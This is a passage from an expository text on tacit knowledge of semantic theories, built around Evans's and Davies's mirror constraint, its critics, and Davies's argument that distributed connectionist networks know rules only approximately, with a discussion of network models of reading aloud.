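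The three patterns are evidence of a shared cause, but none of them constitutes one. They are strongest in combination, since a speaker can show one without another. The clever phrasebook learner generalises when she learns but will lose sentences one at a time, and the speaker with the nutrient supply loses sentences ten at a time but revises them one at a time. Each further pattern that fits the twenty axioms makes it harder to maintain that the causes are separate, even if some contrived mechanism could imitate all three. Wright thinks this kind of evidence is more fundamental than Evans did, because it would determine which neurophysiological theory to accept in the first place.

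### Can one axiom in twenty matter?

It is easier to see how a speaker could have twenty states and not a hundred than to choose between the twenty-axiom and twenty-one-axiom theories, which differ in size by only five per cent. Davies subtitled a 1987 paper "Can a 5% Difference Matter?"

The twenty-one-axiom theory takes the instruction for combining a predicate with a name out of the ten predicate axioms and states it once. Its axiom for 'F' is just that a thing satisfies 'F' if and only if it is bald, and the derivation for 'Fa' goes as follows:

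1. By the combining axiom, 'Fa' is true if and only if the thing that 'a' denotes satisfies 'F'.
2. By the axiom for 'a', that thing is John, so 'Fa' is true if and only if John satisfies 'F'.
3. By the axiom for 'F', John satisfies 'F' if and only if he is bald.
4. So 'Fa' is true if and only if John is bald.

Each sentence's derivation now uses three axioms instead of two, and one of them, the combining axiom, is used for all hundred sentences. 'Fa' and 'Gb' have no word in common, so their derivations share no axiom in the twenty-axiom theory, but they share the combining axiom in the twenty-one-axiom theory. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of sentences, 900 share an axiom in the first theory and all do in the second. Adding one axiom to the twenty therefore changes whether the derivations share an axiom for more than four-fifths of the pairs, and by the mirror constraint each of these changes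 corresponds to a difference in what causes the speaker's understanding.

Loss of understanding is of limited help in detecting the combining state. If that state failed, the speaker would lose all hundred sentences, but a severe enough injury might do the same to a speaker with only the twenty states. Davies turned to revision, which could work as in this invented case. Some people tell our speaker that she has three sentences wrong: 'Fa' is true if and only if John *used to be* bald, 'Gb' is true if and only if Harry *used to be* happy, and 'Hc' needs a similar change.

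If she has only the twenty states, her knowledge of how to combine a name with a predicate is spread over her ten predicate states. She revises the states for 'F', 'G' and 'H', so thirty sentences now describe the past, while the other seventy keep their old meanings until someone corrects those predicates too. If she has a separate combining state, she can change that state alone, so that joining any predicate to a name means that the person once had the feature. All hundred sentences then change together, including the seventy whose predicates nobody has mentioned.

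A shift in all hundred sentences is good evidence for the combining state, as long as the speaker did not consciously reason from three examples to the rest. A shift in only thirty is weaker evidence against it, because a speaker who has a combining state might still attribute the change to the three predicates. That evidence would be stronger if people corrected her on nine predicates in turn and she still understood the tenth in the old way.

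Evans's count fits the smaller theory. Wright, whose version of the example has twenty-one axioms, asks why Evans required only twenty states, and finds the answer in how Evans defines the dispositions. Someone with the disposition for 'a' is already ready to respond correctly when 'a' comes with a predicate she knows, so a twenty-first disposition would add nothing. Wright makes this one of his criticisms of Evans. The mirror constraint is more flexible. It requires a causal common factor for whatever the derivations share, but that factor need not be a disposition belonging to a particular word, so a twenty-first state that helped with every sentence would qualify.

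### Stored rules, built-in rules and level 1.5

Syst's fifteen states could take more than one form. She might store each rule as a statement in some inner code, with a general mechanism that looks up the three relevant statements whenever she sees a string. Or, instead of statements, she might have fifteen small processors, one of which responds to an initial B by producing /b/. The causal common factor for the 25 strings is the stored statement about B in the first case and the B-processor in the second. Davies's definition covers both cases, so Syst tacitly knows the rule in either one.

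A system could not store all its rules as statements, and at least one has to be part of how its mechanism works. The mechanism that looks up the statement about the letter B and acts on it itself follows a rule, roughly "find the statement that fits the letter and produce the sound it specifies". If that rule were only another stored statement, the system would need a further mechanism to act on it, and so on.

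A stored statement of a rule is also not enough for tacit knowledge. List may remember from school that B makes the sound /b/, and so know the rule explicitly, but the rule plays no part in his reading as long as he reads 'BAM' from his memorised list. Or a program might contain the instruction for B in 25 places, once for every string that begins with B. It would use a copy of the rule each time it read one of these strings, but it would not meet the criterion, which requires a single state to be at work in all 25 cases. If a programmer changed one copy, the other 24 would stay as they were.

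Built-in rules count, so failing to find a written rule in a neural network's weights does not disqualify the network. But Davies concluded that the way networks with distributed representations code their inputs keeps them from strictly meeting the requirement.

The criterion also leaves open the order in which the inner causes act. Syst may deal with her three letters from left to right, from right to left, or all at once. A speaker of Evans's language may settle whom the sentence is about before or after she settles what it attributes to him. The derivations above have numbered steps, but the mirror constraint requires only that sentences whose derivations share an axiom also share a cause. This fits Chomsky's warning that a derivation in a grammar is not a record of how anyone produces a sentence.

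The philosopher Christopher Peacocke calls descriptions of this sort "level 1.5" explanations in *Explanation in Computational Psychology* (1986). The name refers to the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr said one can explain a system that processes information. Level 1 specifies which output the system computes for each input, level 2 specifies the algorithm it uses to do so, and level 3 specifies the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Peacocke's level falls between the first two and specifies what information the system uses in its computation, without specifying how it uses it.

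Syst and List are the same at level 1 because they give the same pronunciation for every string. They differ at level 1.5, where Syst uses information about fifteen letters in their positions and List uses information about 125 whole strings. A second reader who used the same fifteen rules as Syst but worked from right to left, or who had processors where Syst has stored statements, would match Syst at level 1.5 and differ from her only at lower levels.

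Tacit knowledge in Evans's and Davies's sense belongs at level 1.5, which limits what one can infer from it. One can't infer how long a reader will take over 'BAM', or which letter she will look at first, from the fact that she tacitly knows the fifteen rules. Conversely, an experimenter who discovers that a reader handles all three letters at once has learned something about the reader's algorithm, but still has to find out whether the same state deals with B in 'BAM' and 'BEN'.

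## Objections to crediting the inner state with a rule

Suppose an experimenter finds twenty states in a speaker of Evans's language, each involved in understanding the right ten sentences. Evans and Davies would credit her with tacit knowledge of the twenty axioms. Some critics accept that she has these states but doubt that they have anything to do with what words denote. Others doubt that she *knows* the axioms, or that something she could never recognise can be a rule for her.

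### Wright's criticisms of Evans

Wright wanted a theory of meaning to help explain how people with finite abilities learn a language in a finite time and understand sentences they have never encountered. He thought Evans had made this harder.

Wright objects that Evans's evidence gives no support to axioms about the meanings of words. A theorist could keep the list theory, with its hundred truth conditions, and add the hypothesis that one neurophysiological state is involved whenever the speaker understands a sentence containing 'a', another whenever she understands one containing 'F', and so on. The list would cover what she understands, and the hypothesis would cover the patterns in which she gains and loses the ability to understand sentences, without any claim about what words denote. Wright therefore asks why a theorist who aims only to describe causes should adopt axioms about meaning.

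Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, defends Davies's mirror constraint against Wright. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Miller answers that any theory that has to yield the right meanings for sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever else we require of it. This is true, but the list theory yields the right meanings too. Davies's point about information is a better answer. The speaker whose hundred memory cells depend on a supply of nutrients has one supply line that is involved in her understanding of every sentence with 'a', so Wright's hypothesis about the brain fits her as well. To exclude her, we have to add that the shared state carries the information that these sentences concern John, and that if this information changed to James, her understanding of all ten sentences would change too. With that addition, the hypothesis includes the axiom for 'a' in other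 words.

Wright also objected that Evans gave no role to the axiom for combining words, though the twenty-one-axiom theory is useless without it. If we know only that 'a' denotes John and that 'F' applies to bald things, nothing follows about 'Fa', which could just be a list of two items. But Evans's twenty dispositions already cover every combination, and Wright could think of no plausible change to the definitions that would give a twenty-first disposition a role. He concluded that Evans had not explained what it is to know the theory's axioms tacitly.

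This is a good objection to Evans's definitions, but not to the mirror constraint, which does not require a disposition for each axiom. A speaker with no separate state for combining words may still tacitly know the twenty-axiom theory.

The charge of circularity is that Evans defined knowledge of names and knowledge of predicates in terms of each other. Wright considers two defences and finds both fair. The first is that we ordinarily think of understanding a name as being able to understand sentences that contain it, provided one understands the rest of the sentence. The second is that a definition can be informative without teaching the idea to someone who lacks it. Still, Wright expects a description of a disposition to specify what it is a disposition to do and in what circumstances. He compares Evans to someone who describes a metal's ductility by what the metal does when it has certain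 other dispositions, but can describe those dispositions only by assuming that the metal is ductile.

The mirror constraint avoids the circle because it refers to whole sentences. An experimenter can look for a state that helps produce the speaker's understanding of the ten sentences containing 'a' and plays no part in understanding the other ninety. He doesn't first have to settle what it is to know a predicate. Those ten sentences are all about John, which then gives the experimenter a reason to connect the state with John.

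Wright's remaining criticism is about method. If Evans is right, theorists need to know which new sentences learners can understand after which examples, and which sentences people stop understanding at the same time, before they can even guess which kinds of word have their own dispositions. Philosophers who build theories of meaning have not collected such data. They have mostly taken their categories from the logician Gottlob Frege and assumed that they would have to rewrite ordinary sentences to fit. In Frege's logic, for instance, "everybody" is a different kind of expression from "John", although "Everybody is bald" seems to have the same structure as "John is bald". Philosophers accepted this distinction because it was useful in logic, without first asking whether learners treat the two words differently.

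Wright admits that this may show only that philosophers have not acted on Evans's account. That seems the right conclusion. The criterion specifies what would make a theory true of a speaker, and there is nothing wrong with devising a theory by reflection alone and testing it later, which Davies's cases of revision suggest is possible. But until someone tests these theories, philosophers are not entitled to claim that speakers know them.

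### The homing pigeon

Wright's own proposal starts from pigeons, which can fly home from places where they have never been. He suggests explaining this ability in stages:

1. A theorist writes a program that takes a description of what a pigeon can sense at a given place and derives an instruction about what to fly towards.
2. Someone works out how a physical device with suitable senses and powers of movement could run the program.
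3. Researchers find out how real pigeons embody such a device.

We need not suppose that pigeons believe what is in the program. A theory of meaning would be the corresponding program for speakers, taking a description of a sentence and deriving a statement of its meaning. Philosophers could write it without empirical research, which is how they have usually worked on such theories. Wright requires the program to have finitely many axioms, since we have no idea how to build a computer that contains infinitely many independent items of information. But he sees no reason why the axioms should match the speaker's inner states one to one, or why each state should be the basis of a separate disposition. He concedes that we urgently need an explanation of what it is to "embody" information, and he claims only to have indicated the general form of a better account.

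Miller argues that this alternative presupposes the Evans-Davies account instead of replacing it. There is a good case for his view. Requiring finitely many axioms does not rule out the list theory, which has only a hundred. The list theory and the twenty-axiom theory are both programs that would produce a speaker's understanding of Evans's language. If the phrasebook learner embodies the list and another speaker embodies the twenty axioms, some internal difference between them must make this so. The obvious candidate is that, in the second speaker, sentences whose derivations share axioms also share causes, as Davies requires.

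The looser match that Wright wants is harmless in some cases. Perhaps two states correspond to the axiom for 'a' but always work together, in all ten sentences. They still make up a causal common factor. Now suppose instead that one state handles 'a' with the predicates 'F' to 'J', and a separate state handles it with 'K' to 'O'. The speaker's understanding of 'Fa' and of 'Ka' would then have no cause in common that concerns John. If Wright accepts that these two states jointly embody the axiom, it is hard to see why the phrasebook learner's ten separate memories should not jointly embody it too, and then she would embody all twenty axioms. Wright could refuse to choose between equivalent programs, but that would mean giving in to Quine. So he needs something like the mirror constraint, even if it can be less strict than Davies's version. (How scattered a state can be and still count as one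 state is a harder problem for neural networks.)

### Evans's rat and the isolation of tacit states

Evans denied that the twenty states are beliefs, even if they carry information about what words mean, because each serves only one purpose. He compares them to the state of a rat that avoids a poisonous food after it made the rat sick. We might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this adds nothing to those facts. We would have some reason to speak of belief if the rat also began keeping its young away from the food and moving some of the food to a rival's feeding place.

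Wright thinks the case for treating a speaker's grasp of the axioms as belief is weaker than the case for the rat's supposed belief, since we can at least imagine the rat becoming more resourceful. He can find no desire that leads a speaker to use the axiom for 'a' to work out what sentences mean, and nothing else she would do with the axiom if her desires were different. A speaker's knowledge of what a whole sentence means is different, because she can use it to lie, to agree with someone, or to decide that it would be wiser to say nothing.

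The philosopher John Campbell objected that some ordinary knowledge has few uses, such as knowing the plot of *Bleak House*. Wright replies that what people do with such knowledge still varies with their other beliefs and desires. One reader may use it to pass an exam, another to spoil the ending for a friend. Wright also doesn't think it would help to call the inner state an intention to follow a convention. Someone with an intention can misjudge how to carry it out, notice the failure and try another way, but it is hard to see what this would amount to for an axiom.

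Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, uses the term "subdoxastic" for states that help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs. His main example is stored rules of grammar, although he doubts that speakers really store them in that form. He finds them inaccessible to consciousness and isolated from reasoning, two of the features that Davies later listed. To illustrate the isolation, suppose you believe that if *r* is a rule of your language, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that *r* is a rule of your language, you will probably conclude that he is, but you will not if *r* is merely stored in whatever processes your speech.

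Inferential isolation seems to matter even where conscious access is possible, as in an experiment by E. H. Hess that Stich discusses. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a woman, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched picture but could not explain why. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked, so they perhaps had access to the information. Yet a man who had noticed that her earlobes were also enlarged would not have inferred that several of her features were. Stich therefore does not call the state that registered her pupils a belief, but he allows that the steps from such states to beliefs may be very like inference. If so, a speaker may get from her states for 'a' and 'F' to an understanding of 'Fa' by a kind of inference that does not start from beliefs.

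Evans adds that a speaker need not have the concepts we use to describe her state. A small child may understand "John is bald" without having the concept of denoting, and without that concept she cannot believe that "John" denotes John.

### Whether it matters that the state is not a belief

If knowing something requires believing it, these arguments show that tacit knowledge is not knowledge in the ordinary sense. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that it isn't knowledge of any kind, because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons, justifications or concepts.

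Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, ask what anyone would gain by showing that the states are beliefs. It might matter to a philosopher such as Dummett, who thinks a theory of meaning has to explain how using a language is rational. Waights Hickman holds a similar view. She argues that speakers' competence consists partly in knowledge of semantic facts and principles that is available to their reasoning, and she calls this knowledge implicit rather than tacit. If she is right, speakers have more than Evans and Davies require, and the criterion leaves out something important about understanding a language.

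Whether a speaker's state counts as ordinary knowledge of a rule matters much less to somebody who wants to know how her understanding comes about. Chomsky suggested the word "cognize" for a speaker's relation to her grammar. An experimenter who used it instead of "know" would make the same predictions about what a speaker will learn, lose and revise. Evans and Davies can therefore drop the claim to ordinary knowledge and keep everything they need for these predictions.

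But if the word "know" is this elastic, it may apply too widely. Johnson and Lepore discuss an old objection that people could then be said to tacitly know a theory of digestion, since they can't explain how their stomachs digest some things and reject others. The usual reply is that linguistic abilities produce beliefs, such as the belief that "Sta nevicando" means that it is snowing, and digestion doesn't. Davies's requirement that a system's inputs and outputs represent something also excludes digestion, because a piece of bread, unlike a sentence, doesn't represent anything.

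### Rules that nobody can consult

In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), John Searle makes the more basic objection that a mental state can have a content of its own only if the person could in principle become conscious of it. In his view, the patterns of behaviour that linguists attribute to unconscious rules are useful to the organism, but their causes are neurophysiological and include no rule.

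In *The Explanation of Cognition*, Searle (1997) contrasts his own driving in Britain with the behaviour of his dog Ludwig. Searle follows the rule "drive on the left". He can think about the rule, understands its terms and could break it, and he will swerve to the right to avoid a pothole. Ludwig jumps to catch tennis balls that bounce off a wall. A cognitive scientist might claim that Ludwig unconsciously follows a rule about angles of incidence and reflection, the elasticity of the ball and air friction. But Ludwig has none of these concepts, and he could never become aware of the rule or treat it as a standard for his jumps. Searle lists eight features of ordinary rule-following and finds only two clearly present in explanations of this kind: the content of the rule is supposed to be a cause, and equivalent rules can differ in what they explain. He doubts that these two can be present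 without the rest.

Searle is closer to Evans and Davies than one might expect on rules that produce the same results. Given how British cars are built, "drive on the left" has the same results as "keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line", but he insists that he follows only the first. Evans and Davies can also agree with him that speakers do not follow axioms in the way he follows the rule of the road. Their criterion does not credit Searle's dog Ludwig with knowledge of physics merely because physics fits his jumps. An experimenter would have to find, for example, a single state that carried information about the ball's elasticity and affected every jump that depends on that elasticity.

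Searle's claim about consciousness is harder to dismiss, but the proposal doesn't depend on settling it. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, replies that few cognitive scientists care whether deeply unconscious rules count as mental. A shared inner cause can explain a speaker's pattern of learning and loss whether or not it counts as mental. Searle also raises a fair question about information when he asks what fact about a brain makes something inside it a representation. This matters because the standard reason for denying that a falling stone computes the equation it obeys is that the stone contains no representations. Wright left much the same question open when he spoke of embodying information, and the mirror constraint alone doesn't answer it.

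G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker, who follow Wittgenstein, object to the idea of a hidden rule. They argue in *Language, Sense and Nonsense* (1984) that rules are standards people use to teach, correct and justify what they do. A rule that no speaker has ever used in this way, and that linguists have yet to discover, is therefore not a rule. This is a reasonable point about the word "rule", and it counts against anyone who claims that speakers obey hidden instructions. But the phrasebook learner and the speaker with twenty states would still differ in which new sentences they could understand, and that difference would still need explaining. Evans and Davies could explain it by talking about states that carry information, without using the word "rule".

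### Simulating another mind

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, suggests that Davies's criterion is too permissive. She discusses two accounts of how people predict what others will think and do. Theory theorists hold that we use a tacit theory of how thoughts and feelings interact, while simulationists hold that we put ourselves in the other person's position and let our own thinking run its course. Heal argues that if we accept Davies's criterion, simulation may turn out to be a way of having a tacit theory, even though the two accounts look like rivals.

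In her deliberately unrealistic example, a man carries a spare heart inside him for experiments. When he wonders what will happen to a friend's heart after she climbs three flights of stairs, mechanisms he knows nothing about send suitable signals to the spare heart and record what it does. It then occurs to him that his friend's heart rate will rise to 120 beats per minute.

The size, layout and muscle resilience of the man's heart each affect a group of his answers. If an operation changed one of these features, the answers that depend on it would change together, and the others would stay the same. A good theory of the heart would have a separate axiom for each feature, used to derive the same answers that the feature affects. The man's answers therefore have common causes wherever their derivations share an axiom. By Davies's criterion, he has a tacit theory of hearts simply because he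 has a heart he can consult. The same goes for somebody who uses her own mind to predict what others will do.

Heal mentions two differences between this case and the usual examples of tacit knowledge, both of which Peacocke pointed out to her. If other people's hearts are like the spare one, the man's theory is bound to be true, and it makes no sense to suppose that he has forgotten part of it. She thinks these differences make his tacit knowledge superior to the ordinary kind, and so give no reason to deny that he has it.

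Davies hoped to keep simulation and theory apart by restricting what the simulator imagines. To predict what someone who believes that it's raining will do, the simulator should imagine that it is raining, not that she *believes* it is raining. The process inside her then deals with rain, so it doesn't embody principles about beliefs. Heal replies that the simulator still starts from the thought that somebody believes it's raining and ends with a thought about what he will do. The criterion concerns how the final thought depends on the first, whatever she imagines along the way.

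Stich and Shaun Nichols wanted a further condition for having a theory, that it be stored outside the system we use for our own practical reasoning. Someone who used a separate, spare mind to think about other minds would then have a theory of them, but someone who used her own mind would not. Heal doubts that anything central to the philosophy of mind depends on this difference. She sees more promise in requiring that a theory consist of sentence-like representations, although she expects endless disagreement about what that means. Davies could not accept such a requirement without changing his account, because it would exclude a reader whose fifteen letter-sound rules are small processors rather than stored statements.

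Heal's own solution leaves the criterion as it is. She suggests that thinking about other people's thoughts extends the ability to think about their subject matter, much as wondering what would happen if it rained extends the ability to judge that it is raining. There may be no humanly knowable theory that predicts which thoughts will follow from particular beliefs and desires. If so, a simulator cannot tacitly know such a theory, because there are no derivations for her inner causes to mirror. This may keep simulation distinct from tacit knowledge of a theory, but it doesn't resolve the spare heart case, since there could well be a good theory of hearts.

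If the man learns that his friend's heart rate actually reached 140, his spare heart stays as it was and the correction does not spread to his other answers, so the heart fails Davies's test of revision. This may not exclude the heart, because Davies used revision as evidence of a shared cause that carries information, not as a condition of tacit knowledge. If some principles of grammar are innate, as Chomsky believes, then perhaps no correction could change those either, and making revision a condition would force us to deny that speakers tacitly know them.

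The criterion does seem too generous if it is meant to distinguish having a theory of something from having a working model of it. It is not too generous for Evans's purpose, because it still excludes the phrasebook learner. But even in his simple language, finding shared causes does not settle what the axioms are about. Suppose a speaker predicts how her neighbour will understand 'Fa' by noticing how she understands it herself. The same twenty states now produce her predictions about her neighbour, in the same overlapping groups of ten. By the criterion, she tacitly knows twenty axioms about how her neighbour understands words, as well as twenty about what the words mean. An experimenter who has found the shared causes also has to look at what the inputs and outputs represent to tell the two sets of axioms apart.

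## Davies's argument that distributed networks do not strictly know rules

In the late 1980s many psychologists took up neural networks as models of the mind, an approach known as connectionism. In two papers from 1989 and 1990, Davies asked whether such a network could tacitly know a rule in his sense. He concluded that if a network uses distributed representations, the claim that it tacitly knows a rule is at best approximately true. His argument is mostly about the network's inputs. A mechanism can treat several inputs alike only if they share something it can respond to, and Davies thought the inputs in these networks do not.

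### What a shared cause needs from its inputs

Suppose that one of the rules used by Syst, the reader with fifteen letter-sound rules, is a small processor for initial B. Each string she sees puts her into some inner state, and 25 of these states must trigger the processor while the other 100 must not. The processor needs some physical feature that the 25 states share and the others lack, because it cannot directly detect that a state represents a string beginning with B.

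Davies calls such a feature a syntactic property. He took the idea from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and it has to meet three conditions:

- It is a physical property of the state, though possibly a complicated one, as the shape of a letter is.
- It goes with what the state represents, so that states with the same meaning in the relevant respect have the same property.
- It fixes what the state causes.

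Fodor compared a symbol's syntax to the shape of a key, which determines which locks the key will open. The colour of the ink in a printed word is physical, but it is not syntactic because it normally has nothing to do with the word's meaning. Being about John is not syntactic either, because it is related to meaning but is not a physical property. A watermark behind every occurrence of John's name would be physical and would correlate with meaning, but if no reader could see it, it would not be syntactic because it would not affect how the name was read.

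In a conventional computer program this is easy to arrange, because the code for a symbol is the same string of digits wherever the symbol occurs. The connectionist Paul Smolensky used the example of coffee to show that networks can be different. Suppose a network represents a cup of coffee by a pattern over units that stand for small features, such as an upright container, a hot liquid, a burnt smell and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup leaves a pattern that represents coffee as it is in a cup, hot, liquid and in contact with porcelain. Subtracting the pattern for an empty can from the pattern for a can of coffee leaves a different remainder, because the coffee in a can is dry grounds. The remainders resemble one another, but they need not have any single pattern in common.

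Budding traces this to what Smolensky called the dimension shift. We describe the task in terms of things like coffee, whereas the units code finer features, and which features matter depends on the context.

Davies's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. A system strictly knows a rule tacitly only if one causal common factor is at work in all the cases that the rule covers.
2. One factor can be at work in all these cases only if the input states share a syntactic property that engages it.
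3. In a network with distributed representations, the pattern for an item shifts with its context, so the inputs containing that item have no single pattern in common.
4. These inputs therefore share no syntactic property that goes with the item.
5. A weight affects the result only when the unit it leads from is active. Since different units are active in different contexts, no single pattern of weights does the work in all the cases.
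6. The network therefore has no strict causal common factor for the rule. At best, it has sets of causes that largely overlap, and the claim that it tacitly knows the rule is approximately true.

### A network for the hundred sentences

Evans's language shows when this argument applies. A network might receive one of the hundred sentences and have to indicate whom the sentence is about and what it attributes to him. We can set the predicates aside and consider only how the network gets from the name 'a' to John.

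In the simplest design, each name has its own input unit. The unit for 'a' has a strong connection to an output unit for John, and the network uses this connection to process all ten sentences containing 'a'. The connection is therefore a causal common factor, so the network tacitly knows that 'a' denotes John.

The names can also be spread over several units. If 'a' always activates units 1, 2 and 3, and 'b' always activates units 3, 4 and 5, then unit 3 helps to code both names, so the representation is distributed. But the pattern for 'a' is still the same in every sentence, and so is the set of connections that leads from it to John. Davies's third premise is therefore false of this network, and his conclusion doesn't follow. In *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (1996), Plaut, McClelland and colleagues list as a principle of their approach that the weights encoding one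 relationship also encode many others. Sharing weights in this way does not by itself exclude a common factor either.

The argument needs a network in which the pattern for 'a' depends on the predicate, as in this example:

| Sentence | Units active for 'a' |
|---|---|
| 'Fa' | 1, 2, 3 |
| 'Ga' | 2, 3, 4 |
| 'Ha' | 1, 3, 4 |
| 'Ia' | 1, 2, 4 |

The other six predicates reuse these four patterns. Each of the four units has a connection of weight 1 to the output unit for John, and the network picks the person whose output unit receives the highest total. John gets a total of 3 every time, so the network is always right. Any two of the patterns have two units in common, but no unit belongs to all four, and so no connection is at work in all ten sentences. (The output unit for John is active in all of them, but it is part of the result that needs explaining. Ten separate memories could lead to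 it just as well.)

By Davies's strict standard this network does not know that 'a' denotes John, but it does well on revision, the test he thought most telling. Suppose somebody teaches it that 'Fa' is about James, and that learning changes only the connections from active units, as in the usual training method. Units 1, 2 and 3 now point to James, while unit 4 still points to John. When the network next receives 'Ga', James gets 2 and John gets 1. The same happens with the other patterns, so one correction has changed all ten sentences. This gives some substance to the phrase "approximately true", because the twenty-axiom theory correctly predicts how the network will generalise the correction, although nothing in the network strictly corresponds to the axiom.

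### How much the argument rests on exact sameness

The pattern does shift in some networks, and one can measure how far. The argument is weak where it infers from this that the sentences share no syntactic property. In the example, all ten sentences containing 'a' activate at least two of units 1 to 4, which is a physical property. If no other name activates more than one of these units, this property correlates with being about John and ensures that the answer is John, so it meets all three of Fodor's conditions.

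So the argument depends on reading the second premise strictly, as requiring the shared property to be an identical pattern. Mechanisms in general do not need identical inputs. A thermostat switches the heating on at both 12 and 15 degrees, and nobody would say that it has a separate cause for each temperature.

Davies has a good reason to require the same pattern every time. If any physical property counted as syntactic, ten unrelated patterns would share one, the property of being one of those ten. The phrasebook learner's separate memories would then share a syntactic property too, and the criterion would exclude nobody. Requiring the same pattern prevents this. Anyone who relaxes the requirement has to explain how similar the patterns must be, and why a mechanism that responds to all of them counts as one mechanism. Budding proposes a relaxed requirement for language models, in which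 the patterns must be close but need not be identical.

### Four levels of modularity

One might hope to decide whether several units make up a single mechanism by checking whether they are in the same place. Davies's 1989 paper explains why this would be a mistake. Something is modular if it consists of separable parts, and he distinguishes four levels at which this could be true of a speaker or a network:

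- A *theory* is modular if it has separate axioms for separate matters, as the twenty-axiom theory has for separate words.
- The *processing* is modular if there is a separate causal common factor for each of those axioms.
- A *network* is modular if separate groups of units and weights do the separate jobs.
- The *tissue* of a brain is modular if the separate jobs are done in separate places.

The mirror constraint links only theory and processing, so the common factor for 'a' could be scattered over the whole brain. Similarly, a computer often stores a document in fragments across a disk, mixed with fragments of other documents, yet a user can still open, edit or delete it as a unit. A scratch on the disk might damage parts of twenty documents without showing which fragments belonged to the same document.

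Storing sentences physically close together does not prove that they share a common factor either. Davies's speaker with the hundred memory cells stores all ten sentences containing 'a' side by side, but as ten separate statements.

Davies places the description of a network by its units and weights at a level between descriptions of the processing and of the tissue. Connectionist networks typically depart from modularity at this level, because the same weights do many jobs and the weights that do one job vary with the context. Only this variation threatens modularity in the processing. If a network always used the same weights for the same job, it could have a strict common factor for every axiom, even if those weights also did other jobs.

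Davies thought that if some human thinking is strictly causally systematic, a network that is only approximately so is not a correct model of it. He also argued that our thinking with concepts must be systematic and therefore requires a *language of thought*. On this hypothesis, which is Fodor's, we think in inner sentences built from parts that recur in different combinations.

### Schröder's objections

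The philosopher Jürgen Schröder criticised both parts of this position in 1998. He objected that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to show that the input states belong to a language of thought. A red light on a dashboard has a physical property that goes with its meaning and determines what it causes, but the light has no parts that could combine with others to mean something new. Davies's three conditions allow an input state to lack such parts too. Schröder also thought that Davies's argument for the systematicity of thought assumed what it was meant to prove.

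His other objection is that the criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. Neither has strict causal common factors, so by the strict standard neither knows any rules. This seems wrong, because correcting the network on 'Fa' also corrected it on the other nine sentences, which would not happen with a table. Davies can reply that the network, unlike the table, comes close to meeting his criterion, but that reply needs a scale of closeness, which his definition of the criterion doesn't include.

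Schröder proposed redefining causal systematicity so that networks and tables would no longer be in the same class. He connected his version with the idea that one structure can underlie several dispositions, as a metal's structure underlies its capacity to conduct both heat and electricity. A single set of weights could then underlie a reader's dispositions to pronounce B as /b/ and D as /d/, without a separate part for each. He also separated two questions that Davies had treated together, suggesting that a rule might be psychologically real even if it does not cause anything by itself.

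This fits distributed networks better than Davies's version does, but it raises two problems. First, the phrasebook learner's hundred memories, taken together, are also a single structure, so excluding her requires a further condition, perhaps that a change to a small part of the structure must affect many answers. Second, if one structure can be the basis of all twenty of Evans's dispositions, it is no longer clear what would make the twenty-axiom theory rather than the twenty-one-axiom theory true of a speaker. Evans and Davies could distinguish these theories because they counted causes.

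### Clark's two kinds of network

Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, described two ways a network might be related to a theory of competence. On the classical view, the processing depends on explicit or tacit knowledge of the theory. Clark attributes the usual connectionist alternative to Smolensky and calls it "Newtonian". Newton's laws describe the motion of ordinary objects very well, although physicists now explain that motion by deeper laws. Similarly, the theory of competence describes an idealised part of what the network does, but the network doesn't do it *because* it knows the theory.

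Clark contrasts this with a "rogue" account, in which there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them actually embodies the knowledge that the theory sets out.

Davies's conclusion is close to the Newtonian account, on which tacit knowledge does not explain the network's behaviour. But Davies allows that the claim of tacit knowledge may be nearly true, and a nearly true claim about causes can still explain a good deal. The rogue account also shows that part of a network might know the rules strictly while the rest does something else. Psychologists were already arguing over two theories of reading aloud that differed in much this way.

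### The network that read aloud

English spelling is a good test because it mostly follows rules but often breaks them. GAVE and MINT are regular, while HAVE and PINT are exceptions. Skilled readers can pronounce all four, as well as invented words such as MAVE and BINT. *Dual-route* theorists, among them the psychologist Max Coltheart, explained this by proposing that readers have one mechanism that looks up whole words, which they need for HAVE and PINT, and another that applies stored letter-sound rules, which they need for MAVE and BINT.

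In *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming*, Seidenberg and McClelland (1989) trained one network to turn the spelling of 2,897 one-syllable words into sounds. They gave it no entries for individual words and no pronunciation rules, and it used the same procedure for every string of letters. It reproduced many findings about human readers, including which words they find hard.

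But the network was bad at invented words. Critics led by the psychologist Derek Besner pointed this out in 1990, and concluded that the network had in effect learned a look-up table and still needed a second route. Seidenberg and McClelland (1990), in *More Words but Still No Lexicon*, conceded that people did better but disputed the scoring. The critics had marked the network wrong for pronouncing KEAD to rhyme with "head", although most of the -EAD words in its training set rhyme that way. By Seidenberg and McClelland's own count, the network got 13.5 per cent wrong on a list of words like MAVE, 25 per cent on a second list after they removed four disputed items, and 41.3 per cent on a list that included oddities like VAWX and FAIJE. They blamed its small vocabulary, about a tenth of an adult's, and a way of coding sounds that made similar sounds hard to tell apart.

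Later networks closed most of the gap. *Generalization with Componential Attractors* (Plaut and McClelland, 1993) used an attractor network, in which the units keep influencing one another until their activity settles. *Reading Exception Words and Pseudowords* (Plaut, McClelland and Seidenberg, 1995) used a simpler feedforward network, in which activity passes once from input to output. Both networks got more than 99 per cent of their training words right. The table gives the percentage of invented words that each reader pronounced according to the standard letter-sound rules.

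| Reader | Invented from regular words (HEAN, from DEAN) | Invented from exceptions (HEAF, from DEAF) | Mixed list with odd spellings (FRANE, JINJE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| 1989 network | 60.5 | 53.5 | 51.0 |
| 1993 attractor network | 97.7 | 69.8 | 88.8 |
| 1995 feedforward networks | 94.2 | 69.8 | 88.8 |

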